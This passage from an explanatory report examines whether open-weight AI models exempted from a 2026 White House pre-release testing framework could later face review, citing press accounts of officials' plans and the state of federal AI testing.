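### Could an exempt model face review later?

Officials never presented the exemption as permanent. In July, before the framework was ready, an unnamed senior official signalled that the administration might take further action on open-source models over concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open models. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an open model exempt at first might need a review if its abilities jumped sharply.

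The plan was firmer eight days after the meeting, when a White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they matched the "frontier" capability of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. WIRED's sources said that officials had hoped to settle the guidelines in one go but had to keep revising them because the models were improving so fast. The trade publication PYMNTS also covered the planned change, in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026).

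This change would bring the policy closer to that of 2023 by testing open and closed models alike according to their ability. It would also revive an ambiguity in the July text. The official named GPT-5.6 much as the White House had named GPT-4, which leaves unclear whether the threshold is fixed or rises as the leading models improve. If it rises, an open developer just behind the leaders might avoid testing even if its models were much better at hacking than the ones that alarmed Washington in 2026.

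The lag NTIA described between closed and open models also gives the government time to prepare. Officials learned in April 2026 what Mythos could do, and open models had not caught up by August. The government therefore had at least four months to arrange tests for a dangerous ability it knew was coming to open models. Officials spent part of that time writing an exemption, though by mid-August they were apparently planning to end it.

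The government can review an open model after its release by downloading and testing it without the developer's help, then warn hospitals and banks about what it finds. But the framework reportedly disclaims any restriction on open models after release, so adding them to the programme would help only with future ones.

It is unclear whether the change has happened. As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News. No announcement about open models has turned up since, though officials could amend a private document without announcing it. The government's own testing has also become harder to follow. The small federal division that assesses new AI models had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
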